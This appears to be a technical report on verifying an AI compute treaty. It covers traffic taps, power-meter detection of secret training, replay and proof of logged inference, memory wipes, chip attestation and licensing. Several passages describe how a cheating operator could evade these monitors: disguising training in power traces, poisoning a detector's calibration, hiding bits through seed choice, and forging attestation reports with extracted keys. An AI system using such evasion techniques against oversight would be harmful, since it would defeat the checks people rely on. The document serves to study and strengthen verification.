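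The cap slows training much more for a large model. A single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take more than 15 days. If A shared results every 500 steps, its chips would work for less than an hour and a half and then sit idle for more than two weeks. A could compress the data or share less often, so the cap makes large training runs slow and expensive but doesn't rule them out. Researchers are improving both methods for commercial reasons, so B would need the right to tighten the cap.

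B also has to limit the size of each group, because a cap doesn't prevent training inside a group. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a group of 128 chips working alone would reach the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. Smaller groups would take longer, but they might not be able to serve the largest models efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, has described spreading one part of its inference service across 144 chips, in 18 servers of eight chips each.

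The prototype was not tested against an operator who lies about the traffic. The monitoring software ran on the Prover's servers, so the Prover could alter its readings. A limiter in separate hardware on the cable would be harder to fool, and Amodo has built a prototype of a similar device.

### Reading the power supply

A meter on the power supply gives B another source of evidence, because training draws power in a recognizable pattern. During training, a chip runs data through the model, works backward to find the gradients, and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. In a large run, thousands of chips also pause together about once a second to exchange gradients, and the whole building's power draw dips with each pause.

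Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200, a data-center AI chip. They recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and trained a classifier to distinguish training, inference and other work. Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026) used the same type of chip but trained his detector only on permitted work, so that it flags everything else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) designed a detector for a meter at the edge of the building, where B could install it more easily, and tested the detector on simulated data.

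| Study | Test conditions | Operator not hiding | Operator hiding training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One real chip, five-second recordings, models the classifier had not seen | 97% accuracy across the three kinds of work | At least 99% caught for three unfamiliar tricks, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson | One real chip, small model, 23.4 hours of recordings | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged | All 188 hidden episodes caught, typically within 3 seconds |
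| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building, five-minute windows, at least two readings a second | At least 96% caught, with 1% false alarms | Best trick hides up to 73% of windows, but at least 87% of runs caught within a day |

In the trick that best evaded Gargiulo and Kulp's detection method, the operator trained only a small set of added weights, which shortens the telltale update, and ran ordinary inference between updates. The researchers then wrote a rule that flags the brief dip in power during each update, and detection rose to at least 98%. That is encouraging, but they wrote the rule after seeing the trick, and a government would keep inventing new ones. The four tricks for hiding training also cut its speed by 28% to 69%.

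They also explain why B should own the meter. In an earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari, a classifier that read the chip's built-in power and activity counters reached 98.2% accuracy, but only 42.6% against the hardest disguise. Better classifiers would not prevent cheating, because the operator's software reports those counters and could replay readings from an innocent job.

Kimpson's approach doesn't require anyone to imagine every trick in advance, but it depends on a calibration recording that contains only permitted work. He found that adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of covert training. A would therefore need to slip in only 90 seconds of training while B was calibrating the monitor. B would be unlikely to notice afterward, because the corrupted monitor raised fewer alarms on permitted work and still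 flagged undisguised training almost every time.

False alarms would also multiply. Kimpson's monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of declared work. If each of A's 10,000 chips had such a monitor and this rate held, B would face about 27,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is far too little data to estimate a rate, but even a hundredth as many would keep inspectors very busy.

A meter for the whole building avoids this, and Kimpson and colleagues found that only one of eight hiding strategies worked well against it. In that strategy, the operator varies the amount of work in each training step so much that the rhythm disappears. This doesn't slow the chips down, but in small experiments the model needed 93–267% more computation to learn as much. However, their detector responds to any load with a similar rhythm. In the simulation, the main training run also takes up 90% of the peak AI power. The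 unexplained gap in the June example was about 4% of the chip-hours, equivalent to a run using 4% of A's chips all month. Such a run would be much harder to see, and the simulation treats small training jobs as normal background.

Finer measurements would help, but Daley's warning about what they reveal applies. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A would have good reason to accept a meter that takes two readings a second but refuse a probe that takes ten million.

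### The case for hardware outside the chip

The off-chip approach appeals mainly because its devices are simple. A tap only copies, timestamps and hashes traffic, so inspectors can examine its hardware closely. It can use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer sets after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory doesn't know what the chips will be used for. Some of the FPGAs that Cankaya prices are made on a 28-nanometer process, several generations behind the ones used for AI chips. Older factories could therefore make them, and neither side would have to wait for a new AI chip.

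Similar equipment already works in places where people try to cheat. Germany's stock exchange uses dozens of FPGA-based taps to record trading traffic with precise timestamps, and traders have strong reasons to hide what they do. But A owns the data center, while traders don't own the building that houses the taps.

Boundary taps also look cheap. Cankaya estimates that the materials for a site with 200,000 chips would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of the cost of building the site, even when allowing for a hundred times the expected traffic. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. This fits Harack and colleagues' estimate of several months for off-chip devices, if they mean a first working device and not thousands of them in guarded buildings. Scher and Thiergart consider a more capable device, a secure processor fitted beside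 each AI chip that can check the chip's memory and control its connections. They think one version could be ready to retrofit in under two years.

The doubts mostly concern what happens outside the device. The cost estimates cover parts but leave out years of guarding and inspection, and internal taps would need optical switches that may be in short supply. The scheme also fails if inspectors miss one cable. A could try to signal through radio emissions, the power line or heat, which the tap does not address. Cankaya and colleagues had tested only a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits. Older hardware shows that parts of the design can run at full speed, but the combination remains unproven. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around off-chip systems until research makes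 substantial progress.

B should therefore not rely on any single method. Boundary taps are probably the best place to start, since they cover the most for the least money. A bandwidth cap would slow A's most likely violation, and a power meter might detect that the chips were busy when the log recorded them as idle.

### What a finished recorder would have to show

The best evidence would come from a test lasting months at a site with thousands of chips and real customers, with taps running at full speed. People who control all the software inside the site would try to send out a planted file. If the treaty aims to make a one-terabyte model take at least ten years to leak, the hidden channels together must carry less than about 25 kilobits a second. The current worst-case estimate for A's 10,000 chips is 2 megabits a second, 80 times that limit.

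Another team would play a dishonest B and try to recover any of A's prompts, replies or weights from the hashes and their timing. If it can't, A has some reason to allow the taps.

Honest errors in the record also have to be rare. In the earlier example, B checks 3,200 records to catch a Prover that falsifies one in a thousand. If disk failures and software bugs also spoil one record in a thousand, B can't tell an honest A from a cheating one. A's honest error rate would have to be far lower than that, perhaps one in a hundred thousand.

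Researchers would need to repeat the building-level test of power meters on a real site, with hidden runs that use only a few percent of the chips and an operator who knows how the detector works. The meter would pass if it caught those runs before they reached the treaty's threshold and raised few enough false alarms for inspectors to follow up every one.

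## Checking the record by repeating or proving the computation

At the end of June, B holds a long list of hashes, and A has kept the prompts, replies and job logs they were computed from. The most direct way to check those logs is recomputation, in which trusted hardware repeats some of the logged jobs and B learns whether the results match.

Cankaya's working draft sets out the steps for an inference job:

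1. A's commitments for the period are already in B's hands. Only then does B pick some at random.
2. A supplies the prompts and replies behind those hashes, along with the details needed to repeat the work, such as the model, the type of chip and the software versions.
3. Inside A's own data center, three isolated groups of computers (A trusts one, B another, and a third party the last) hash the data and check that it matches the commitments.
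4. They run the declared model on the same prompts and compare the results with A's record.
5. If everything matches, B learns only that the chosen records passed.

AI chips are too complex for either side to trust completely. In Cankaya's design, a much simpler machine therefore gives the AI chip only the inputs and withholds A's recorded result. A sabotaged chip can't copy the result, so it has to compute it.

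If A can't produce the data behind a hash, it has failed the check. A result that doesn't match is harder to interpret, because A may have run something else, written down the wrong software version, or had a faulty disk. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, and Cankaya doesn't specify how.

### How many jobs to repeat

Suppose 1% of A's records are false, and B would recognize each false one on repeating the computation. B then has a 95% chance of catching at least one after 299 checks, by the formula from the "hello" example, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If 0.1% are false, B needs 2,995 checks. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* checks.

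| Records checked | Chance of a catch if 1% are false | Chance of a catch if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

Running this many checks takes little compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers 3,200 checks of about 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token. The checks take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one chip could do in less than three hours at the speed assumed earlier.

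The formula holds only if A cannot predict B's choices, since A could otherwise keep only those records honest. A missing record must also count as a failure, or A could discard incriminating ones. B must recognize every false record it checks. If it recognizes only half of them, it needs twice as many checks. Finally, *p* is a share of records, and records can differ enormously in size. A could put a whole training run into one "job" among a million small ones, so B should choose chip-hours at random instead of jobs.

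When the treaty limits total training compute, B doesn't have to detect ever smaller percentages of false records. At the assumed chip speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours, and A has to falsify the records for all of them however slowly it trains. Spreading the run over more months lowers the share of false records, but it also gives B more months to find one. If B checks 31 random chip-hours out of the 7.2 million in each month, it has a 95% chance of catching A before the run is complete. A violation that needs little computing, such as asking a forbidden model a few hundred questions, is much harder to catch this way.

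This check rests on the weak assumption that a falsely logged chip-hour will fail it. Suppose A logs an hour for inference that took 40 minutes. Every reply came from the approved model, so every reply passes the check. If A did this throughout June, a third of its 6.9 million approved chip-hours would be free for other work, enough for about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of secret training. B therefore has to work out how fast A's chips could have done the logged work and treat the remaining time as unaccounted for. Cankaya proposes simulating how fully the declared work would occupy each chip and its memory, but the research he expects to rely on was still unpublished when he wrote.

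A may also have used some chips for work that isn't AI, such as a weather simulation. Baker and colleagues suggest that A could move such work to ordinary processors, do it with neural networks instead, or agree to a separate check designed for it. Otherwise B would have to judge from the code or the movement of data whether the job was AI.

### Why honest chips disagree

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds the resulting 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

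An AI chip adds thousands of numbers at a time by splitting them into groups. The grouping depends on the chip's design, the software, and the number of requests the chip handles together (the batch size), which changes constantly as users come and go. Different groupings can give slightly different sums. When two candidate tokens have almost the same score, that small difference can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply can then change too. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters answered the same prompt 1,000 times with its deliberate randomness switched off and produced 80 different replies.

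Besides hiding messages in the small mismatches that B has to excuse, A could run the approved model with less precise weights (quantization) and use the saved computing for something else. It could also add an unreported request to a batch and blame any change in the results on rounding.

### Judging a near match

Karvonen and colleagues found a way to greatly reduce the excusable mismatches. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random numbers to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always generates the same sequence. If A records the seed, the replay uses the same random numbers, and over 98% of the tokens match.

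When a token differs, Token-DiFR measures how far A's token scored below the replay's top choice. Rounding should change the choice only when two tokens score almost equally, while a different model will sometimes pick a token that scores much lower. Averaging these gaps over many tokens distinguishes rounding from a change of model. The check typically runs at three to five times the throughput of the original job, because the whole reply is already available and the chip can process its tokens in parallel.

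The experiments covered three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters and collected about a million tokens for each of nine setups. Five setups were honest, with different chips and software, and four contained a deliberate error.

- **Weights cut from 16 bits to 4.** Token-DiFR separated these replies almost perfectly from honest ones within 300 tokens. Cankaya cites usage data in which an average reply is 600 tokens, so a single reply would often be enough.
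- **Lower precision only in the model's stored notes on the conversation.** This typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, so B would have to pool several replies and could miss a single false one.
- **Slightly more random replies.** On the 30-billion-parameter model, the standard score could not reliably separate these from honest replies when it had to allow for different chips. It could when the verifier's setup matched the provider's.

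A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed samples of the model's internal values and needs only two tokens to detect the 4-bit weights. But A has to save those samples while the model runs, and they don't show whether the software chose the tokens correctly.

Someone could write any text, feed it through the approved model, and record valid internal values for it. The same objection applies to *TOPLOC* (2025), an earlier method that stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Its developers reported that it detected changes to the model, prompt or precision with 100% accuracy and no false positives, but Karvonen and colleagues write that its fixed threshold fails on small changes such as quantization. Still, TOPLOC has worked outside the laboratory. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training project that used TOPLOC to check replies from untrusted computers, up to 100 times faster than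 those computers generated them. But anyone cheating in that project stood to gain a reward, which is a weaker motive than a government would have.

These methods are usable today for catching a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but checking a treaty is harder. Karvonen and colleagues scored their detectors at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 checks on an honest A. Their deliberate errors did not include a lightly fine-tuned copy of the approved model, which is probably the substitution B would worry about most. The next test should include such copies and operators who know the detector. It should also show that no more than about one in 100,000 honest records fails. Amodo Design is building a pilot that combines DiFR with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, but its August 2026 account includes no results.

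### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya thinks B shouldn't have to accept near matches. He attributes most of the apparent randomness to conditions that nobody wrote down. He lists five things for A to record: the type of chip, the exact weights, how A divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step.

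When he held these conditions fixed on unmodified software, repeated runs gave results that were identical to the last bit. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to whole numbers, because the software let different parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finished. Using a different routine to unpack the weights fixed the problem for one of these models, Qwen3 8B.

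He also wrote a program that predicts a GPU's rounding and runs entirely on ordinary processors. For the attention part of a layer in Qwen3-4B processing 4,000 tokens, it predicted all 71 million intermediate values exactly. With such a program, B could check A's work without owning the same chips. Cankaya's estimates of the number of processors needed range from 3 for the 3,200 checks above to about 275 for ten times as many checks of much longer texts. He adds that imitating the rounding probably multiplies both figures by at least ten.

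Exact replay may also let B detect unlogged requests. If A logs a batch of 16 requests but runs a seventeenth with them, the rounding in the results may differ. Cankaya calls this rounding a fingerprint of A's setup, but in his measurements neighboring batch sizes sometimes produce identical results. Once a prompt exceeds about 4,000 tokens, the batch size stops affecting the results of reading it, and the average prompt in the usage data he cites has 5,400. The batch size is more likely to affect the results while the model writes its reply, because identical results become rarer there as the text grows. The contents of the extra request never affect the results for the others. Some developers, including DeepSeek, now use software that gives the same results for any batch size, which makes replay simpler but removes the fingerprint.

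Exact replay seems the better goal for a treaty, which could require A to record the five conditions and avoid the few routines that are truly random. Karvonen and colleagues expect B to keep needing statistical tests, because real services mix chips and software. That is a good argument when a customer is checking a company, because the customer can't control how the service is run.

It would also largely close the leak through small mismatches, provided A can't choose the seeds. If A could try 1,024 seeds for each reply and pick whichever output it wanted, it could hide 10 bits in every reply and still pass an exact check. The seeds should therefore come from a rule that both sides fix beforehand.

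So far the program covers NVIDIA chips and models that use all their parameters for every token. Most frontier models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Repeated runs of several such models matched exactly, and Cankaya expects the program to extend to them. For the method to be usable, researchers would have to replay a frontier model's production logs on different hardware, with live traffic and constantly changing batches, and find that almost every honest record matches exactly.

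### Repeating parts of a training run

Some agreements would allow training under certain conditions. Amodo Design's example is a claim that training is following agreed code and data. Checking this claim requires a training transcript, which records the code, the data in the order the model saw it, the random seeds, and the weights at regular points (checkpoints). B picks two neighboring checkpoints. Trusted hardware then repeats the training between them, starting from the first, and B learns whether the result matches the second.

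In Shavit's 2023 proposal, chips would also save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory. Without these snapshots, A could write a flawless transcript of a run it never did on those chips. In a second paper that year, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud worked on checking the transcript itself. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as proving that no other feasible transcript leads to the observed snapshots. B can repeat segments of the run, and can also test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data that the transcript lists just before it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that logging weights on individual chips was one to five years away.

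The length of a segment largely determines how much of the run B must repeat. On A's 10,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2.9 days. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, it has 417 segments. If four segments are false, B must repeat about 220 of the 417 for a 95% chance of catching one, which is more than half the run. If A instead saves a checkpoint after every ten-second step, there are 25,000 segments, and 300 checks cover only 1.2% of the run. But the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 take up about 1.3 terabytes, so A would have to store about 32 petabytes. The drives would cost around €600,000 at the price quoted earlier. The replay also needs the training software's running totals, and storing them could multiply that cost several times.

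Exact replay is harder for training than for inference. Cankaya did not test replay of training, and he notes that common routines for calculating gradients add numbers in an unpredictable order. Frontier developers already tend to prefer predictable alternatives because they make training more stable. The replay also has to combine gradients in the same order as the thousands of chips in the original run, even if it runs on far fewer chips.

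Researchers have tried several ways around this. *OVIG* (2026) describes bitwise replay as hard to deploy in optimized training and compares gradients instead. It sets a tolerance from measurements of harmless variation, which again gives A some room to deviate undetected. Two honest runs with different random starting weights end in different, equally valid models, so *SciCheck* (2026) judges whether a record looks like a genuine run of the declared procedure. That is useful when nobody fixed the starting point, but B can require A to commit to the starting weights and seeds before training begins. *Training Witnesses* (2026) checks random samples of the training process and aims to prove that a run did not use particular data. This could help enforce a rule against training on, say, material about biological weapons. The paper describes earlier cryptographic certificates of training as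 restricted to tiny architectures.

A convincing demonstration would replay randomly chosen steps from a training run on thousands of chips, using a much smaller and different set of machines. A should also have to show that keeping the transcript slowed its training by only a few percent. In the same test, people playing a dishonest A would try to pass off a run with hidden data or extra steps as the declared one.

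### Showing that the chips hold no other work

Recomputation checks only the work that A declares, so a secret model could be stored on the same machines without appearing in any sampled record. B can force A to delete such a model with a memory wipe. B has A fill the memory with data that B can predict and A can't compress, then asks for the contents of random locations. If A has kept a secret model, A won't have room for all the data and will give wrong answers.

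A wipe in June doesn't show what A did the week before or will do the week after. But if B orders a full wipe every month, A can't carry a partly trained model into the next month unless it smuggles a copy out first. In the worst case from the previous section, A would need about 46 days to leak a one-terabyte model, so it could leak about two-thirds of the model in a month.

Sending enough random data to fill a rack would take two to three hours over a normal fast link, according to Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*. Amodo instead sends a short seed and has the machine calculate the data from it. A could then cheat by storing nothing and recalculating each answer when B asks, so the design makes recalculation slow. Each piece of data depends on many earlier pieces, and B allows only a millisecond for an answer. The processor in Amodo's test could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, but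 recalculating a missing piece took at least 65,536.

This protection takes a lot of computation. In one version, filling 130 gibibytes of memory took about 2,000 times as many hashes as the memory could hold, and would have lasted around 61 hours. Splitting the memory into smaller parts made this much faster. From tests on H200 hardware, Amodo estimates 43 minutes for a tray of newer GB200 chips without disks. With 15 terabytes of disks, it could take over 24 hours, because the test disk slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed. These figures are corrected, as Amodo's first version left out part of the security requirement. A monthly wipe would therefore use about 0.1% of A's computing time without disks, and more than 3% with them. It seems simpler to keep disks out of the machines that B wants to wipe.

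The timing test catches a machine that recalculates the data, but not one that fetches it from another server. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that such protocols commonly assume the machine gets no outside help, but a machine in a data center could easily get it. Cankaya estimates that fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, several hundred times shorter than Amodo's limit. To prevent this, B would have to disconnect the machines from each other or wipe all of them at once. Amodo accepts that everything must be wiped together, but it hasn't yet worked out how to include network switches, which also have memory.

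Some memory has to hold the software that does the wiping. On a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, Amodo overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes. It expects to leave less than one gibibyte on larger systems. If that limit applies to each tray of four chips, A's 2,500 trays could have up to about 2.7 terabytes left between them, enough to hold a one-terabyte model in pieces.

A usable wipe would have to cover a whole group of connected machines, including switches, in less than an hour. The memory left over would need to be well under 400 megabytes per tray, or B would need another way to confirm what it contains. A good test would let attackers hide a file of known size anywhere in the group and see whether they can recover it after the wipe.

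### Replacing the replay with a proof

Recomputation requires A to load its weights and its customers' prompts onto equipment that A doesn't fully control. With a zero-knowledge proof, the weights and prompts could stay on A's own machines. A would publish a commitment to its model, run the model, and produce a proof that this model gave this reply to this prompt. B would check the proof without seeing the weights. Commitments can also hide the prompt and reply.

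Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains, and whoever produces the proof does nearly all the computation. Cankaya reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's pass over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, or well under a second on that chip, so the proof took roughly 2,000 times as long. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds for a 512-token test at the same model size. FlashProve, the Anthropic prototype described earlier, needed only about 72 times as much GPU time as a normal run.

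| System | Largest model in these figures | Reported speed | Seconds per 1,000 tokens (simple division) |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | 392 |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion parameters | 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens | 255 |
| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens a second | 9 |

The comparison is rough, because the systems ran on different hardware and proved slightly different things. Still, it shows how quickly older judgments have become outdated. Karvonen and colleagues called such proofs impractical in 2025, citing an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token reply. That estimate multiplies zkLLM's 803 seconds by the number of tokens. On Cankaya's reading, the 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens, and a finished reply needs only one pass. At that speed, B's 3,000 checks would take about 670 chip-hours, or 0.01% of A's month.

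Splitting the work may speed up proving further. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so that many machines can work in parallel, and links the layers with hashes. Its reported proof sizes are for models much narrower than today's large ones. Speeding up a single operation has a limited effect. In *zkLLMPoT*'s tests on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, the softmax operation took 56–64% of the proving time, so even eliminating that time would make the whole proof less than three times as fast.

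Some methods are much faster but give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the operator commit to every intermediate value and then reveal a few random paths through the model. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof on the same 7-billion-parameter model. But each check reveals the weights along the chosen path, and a rival that made thousands of checks could collect many of them.

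Proofs of training are much further behind. *zkLLMPoT* reports timings for a short test, not a full training run. At the speed in the table, proving training on a trillion tokens would take one machine about 8,000 years, so A would have to prove only a random sample of steps, as with recomputation.

For inference, the main obstacle may now be rounding rather than speed. Systems like zkLLM calculate with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions. The proof therefore describes a very close imitation of what A's chips did, and some of its tokens may differ from the ones A sent to users. B would again have to excuse small mismatches. Cankaya regards reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof as an open problem. If someone solves it for a frontier model, and independent experts confirm that the code proves what it is supposed to, A could answer B's challenges about inference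 without its weights leaving its machines.

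## Trusting the chips

Replaying or proving A's jobs takes extra machines and a lot of stored data, even when B checks only a sample. B could skip much of this if A's chips produced reliable reports of their own work. Some AI chips on sale today can sign such reports, a process called attestation.

### From a secret key to a signed report

Attestation works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the maker burns a secret key into each chip. It also signs a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
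2. When A starts the machine, the hardware hashes the software as it loads. This hash is called the measurement.
3. B sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the measurement, often with a second key that the first one vouches for. Because the number is new, A can't reuse an old report.
4. B checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and compares the measurement with the hash of the software that both sides approved.

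An AI server contains ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as AI chips (GPUs), and B needs a report on each. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the whole chain of reports has been verified. The CPU anchors this chain, as *C8s* (2026) explains, so a flaw in an Intel or AMD processor can undermine B's trust in an NVIDIA chip.

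Attestation shows which code loaded, but as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, points out, it doesn't show that the code is correct. If the approved software lets A run any model, the report will be valid whatever A does, so the software has to record or restrict A's jobs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by Petrie and Aarne, describes one approach, from the company EQTY Lab. The hardware signs a record of the software loaded at the start, then signs a temporary key, which is used to sign all the code and data loaded later. An auditor with the full logs can check that the job ran as claimed.

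A wouldn't want to hand B those logs, so the approved software might have to do the checking itself. Baker and colleagues outline a scheme in which A labels each job as training or inference and declares where in memory the weights and data will be. The software then tests whether the labels are true. A could disguise a forbidden model's weights as ordinary data, and nobody has yet shown that software can reliably detect this.

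A could also start its machines without the approved software, do secret work, and produce no report. To detect this, the chip could keep a permanent count of the reports it has signed, so that A can't delete one without B noticing. B could also add up the chip-hours in the signed reports and compare the total with June's 7.2 million.

### Which AI chips offer it

In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* described NVIDIA's confidential computing system as the only one for AI chips that was entering the market on a large scale. Microsoft's and Google's clouds already offered it on the H100. The H100 version encrypts data traveling between the CPU and the GPU, but it doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory or the fast links between GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. In August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described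 a system that protects the model's weights, the prompts and the replies all the way from the CPU to a group of linked GPUs.

Baker and colleagues also say that Google, Graphcore and Huawei have built or announced versions of confidential computing. Their source for Huawei is a 2024 paper by Dhar and colleagues, which doesn't establish how many Huawei chips in use have the feature. Even less public information is available about other Chinese AI chips. If A is China, many of the 10,000 chips may be unable to produce a report, or the certificates may come from a company B has no reason to trust.

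### The attacks of 2025

Researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing in the autumn of 2025.

| Attack | Research groups | What they broke | Servers affected | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Intel's SGX, AMD's SEV | Older memory (DDR4) | Under €50 |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Intel's SGX | Older memory (DDR4) | Up to about $1,000 |
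| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik | Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP, attestation for NVIDIA GPUs | Current memory (DDR5) | Under $1,000 |

SGX, TDX and the SEV family are the CPU makers' confidential computing features. The WireTap cost is from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), which puts the equipment for the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000. All three attacks required physical access to the server. TEE.fail also required control of the server's operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but A already has that control.

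*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most here because it broke attestation itself on current machines. The team extracted signing keys from Intel processors that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They could then sign false reports for work that had no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from the GPU, by using a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer.

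An earlier study had estimated the cost of such an attack at about $170,000. The drop to under $1,000 matters a great deal to someone who rents a server from a stranger, but much less for a treaty, because $170,000 would not have deterred a state either.

Intel and AMD told the researchers that they consider these attacks out of scope, since users are supposed to trust whoever holds the hardware, though SecurityWeek reports that both companies published advisories. Both had released fixes for BadRAM, a related attack from 2024, and AMD's firmware now runs a check at startup and includes the result in the signed report. Intel has said that an update can't fix the weakness behind TEE.fail on current processors. Some operators have responded by accepting reports only from processors in places they consider secure. B can't do that, because the processors it needs to check are in A's building.

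If B accepts any report with a valid Intel signature, A can steal the key from one server and use it to sign false reports for all of them. B should therefore register the key of every server and accept each key only for its own machine. With eight chips in each server, A has 1,250 servers. To hide the work of 5% of its chips, A would then have to break into about 63 servers, and B would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those by examining 59 of the 1,250 at random.

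That calculation assumes that an examination reveals the break-in. An attacker can use Battering RAM without leaving a trace, according to KU Leuven, so B would have to rely on seals and cameras around the servers. A may also have extracted keys before the treaty was signed, so once inspectors had sealed the servers, B would need them to generate new keys. A could still attack the servers later if it found a way past the seals.

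### An opponent who owns the building

Confidential computing protects a customer who rents machines from a cloud company. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes a design that relies on the company to guard the hardware but treats the software the company runs as untrusted. This makes commercial sense, because customers could move elsewhere and a cloud company that attacked their servers would risk its whole business.

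In the running case, A is the cloud company and also the suspect. It can work on a server for as long as it likes, in a building it controls, with help from its intelligence agencies. It can destroy hundreds of identical chips while practicing, and it has no reason to publish what it learns. B can't move to another supplier. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large generative models, also assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware or swaps the GPUs, but treaty verification can't rely on that assumption.

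Chip security has a mixed record against weaker opponents. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip in 2020, despite its high security certification. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the security features of Intel and AMD processors in 2024. NVIDIA's AI chips also lack a region used only for security. Several experts whom Baker and colleagues interviewed recommend one because a smaller, simpler circuit is easier to protect. Apple, however, has made the equivalent protection on iPhones much harder to bypass. People routinely bypassed it in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with old software.

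AI chips would be harder to improve in this way. Designers give up some speed for security, and they can't repair a flaw in the circuits after manufacturing. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each, roughly NVIDIA's data-center shipments in 2023, would cost $120 billion. They acknowledge that existing features might be secure enough, but they expect A could get around most on-chip methods unless designers make a major effort.

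### Licenses that lock a chip

Attestation shows B what a chip did. Some proposals would also let the chip block computations. With offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless it holds an unexpired license, which is a short message signed by an agreed authority.

This would help with hidden chips, a problem that signed reports can't solve, because the chips would soon stop working unless A could get new licenses for them. The length of the license would matter a lot. Suppose A moves 1,000 freshly licensed chips to a secret site. At the speed assumed earlier, they would do about 10²⁴ FLOP before a 30-day license expired, just enough to reach the treaty's threshold. With a seven-day license, they would do less than a quarter of that.

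Petrie and Aarne think chipmakers could add licensing to existing chips through firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. Many chips already run only firmware signed by their maker, which stops A from simply removing the lock. But someone with physical access can sometimes defeat that protection too.

Whoever issues the licenses can also shut down A's computing, including in its hospitals and banks. Few governments would give a rival that power. Baker and colleagues suggest a weaker form of licensing in which a small set of A's own chips issues the licenses and B watches everything those chips send. B would learn how many licenses exist but couldn't withhold them. A would have to protect the issuing chips from sabotage and keep spares somewhere safe.

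Many plans for international control already include such features. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four include on-chip verification, four include kill-switches, and three include licensing through firmware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing offline licensing now, as a near-term safeguard and a step toward more ambitious hardware.

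### A second processor to watch the first

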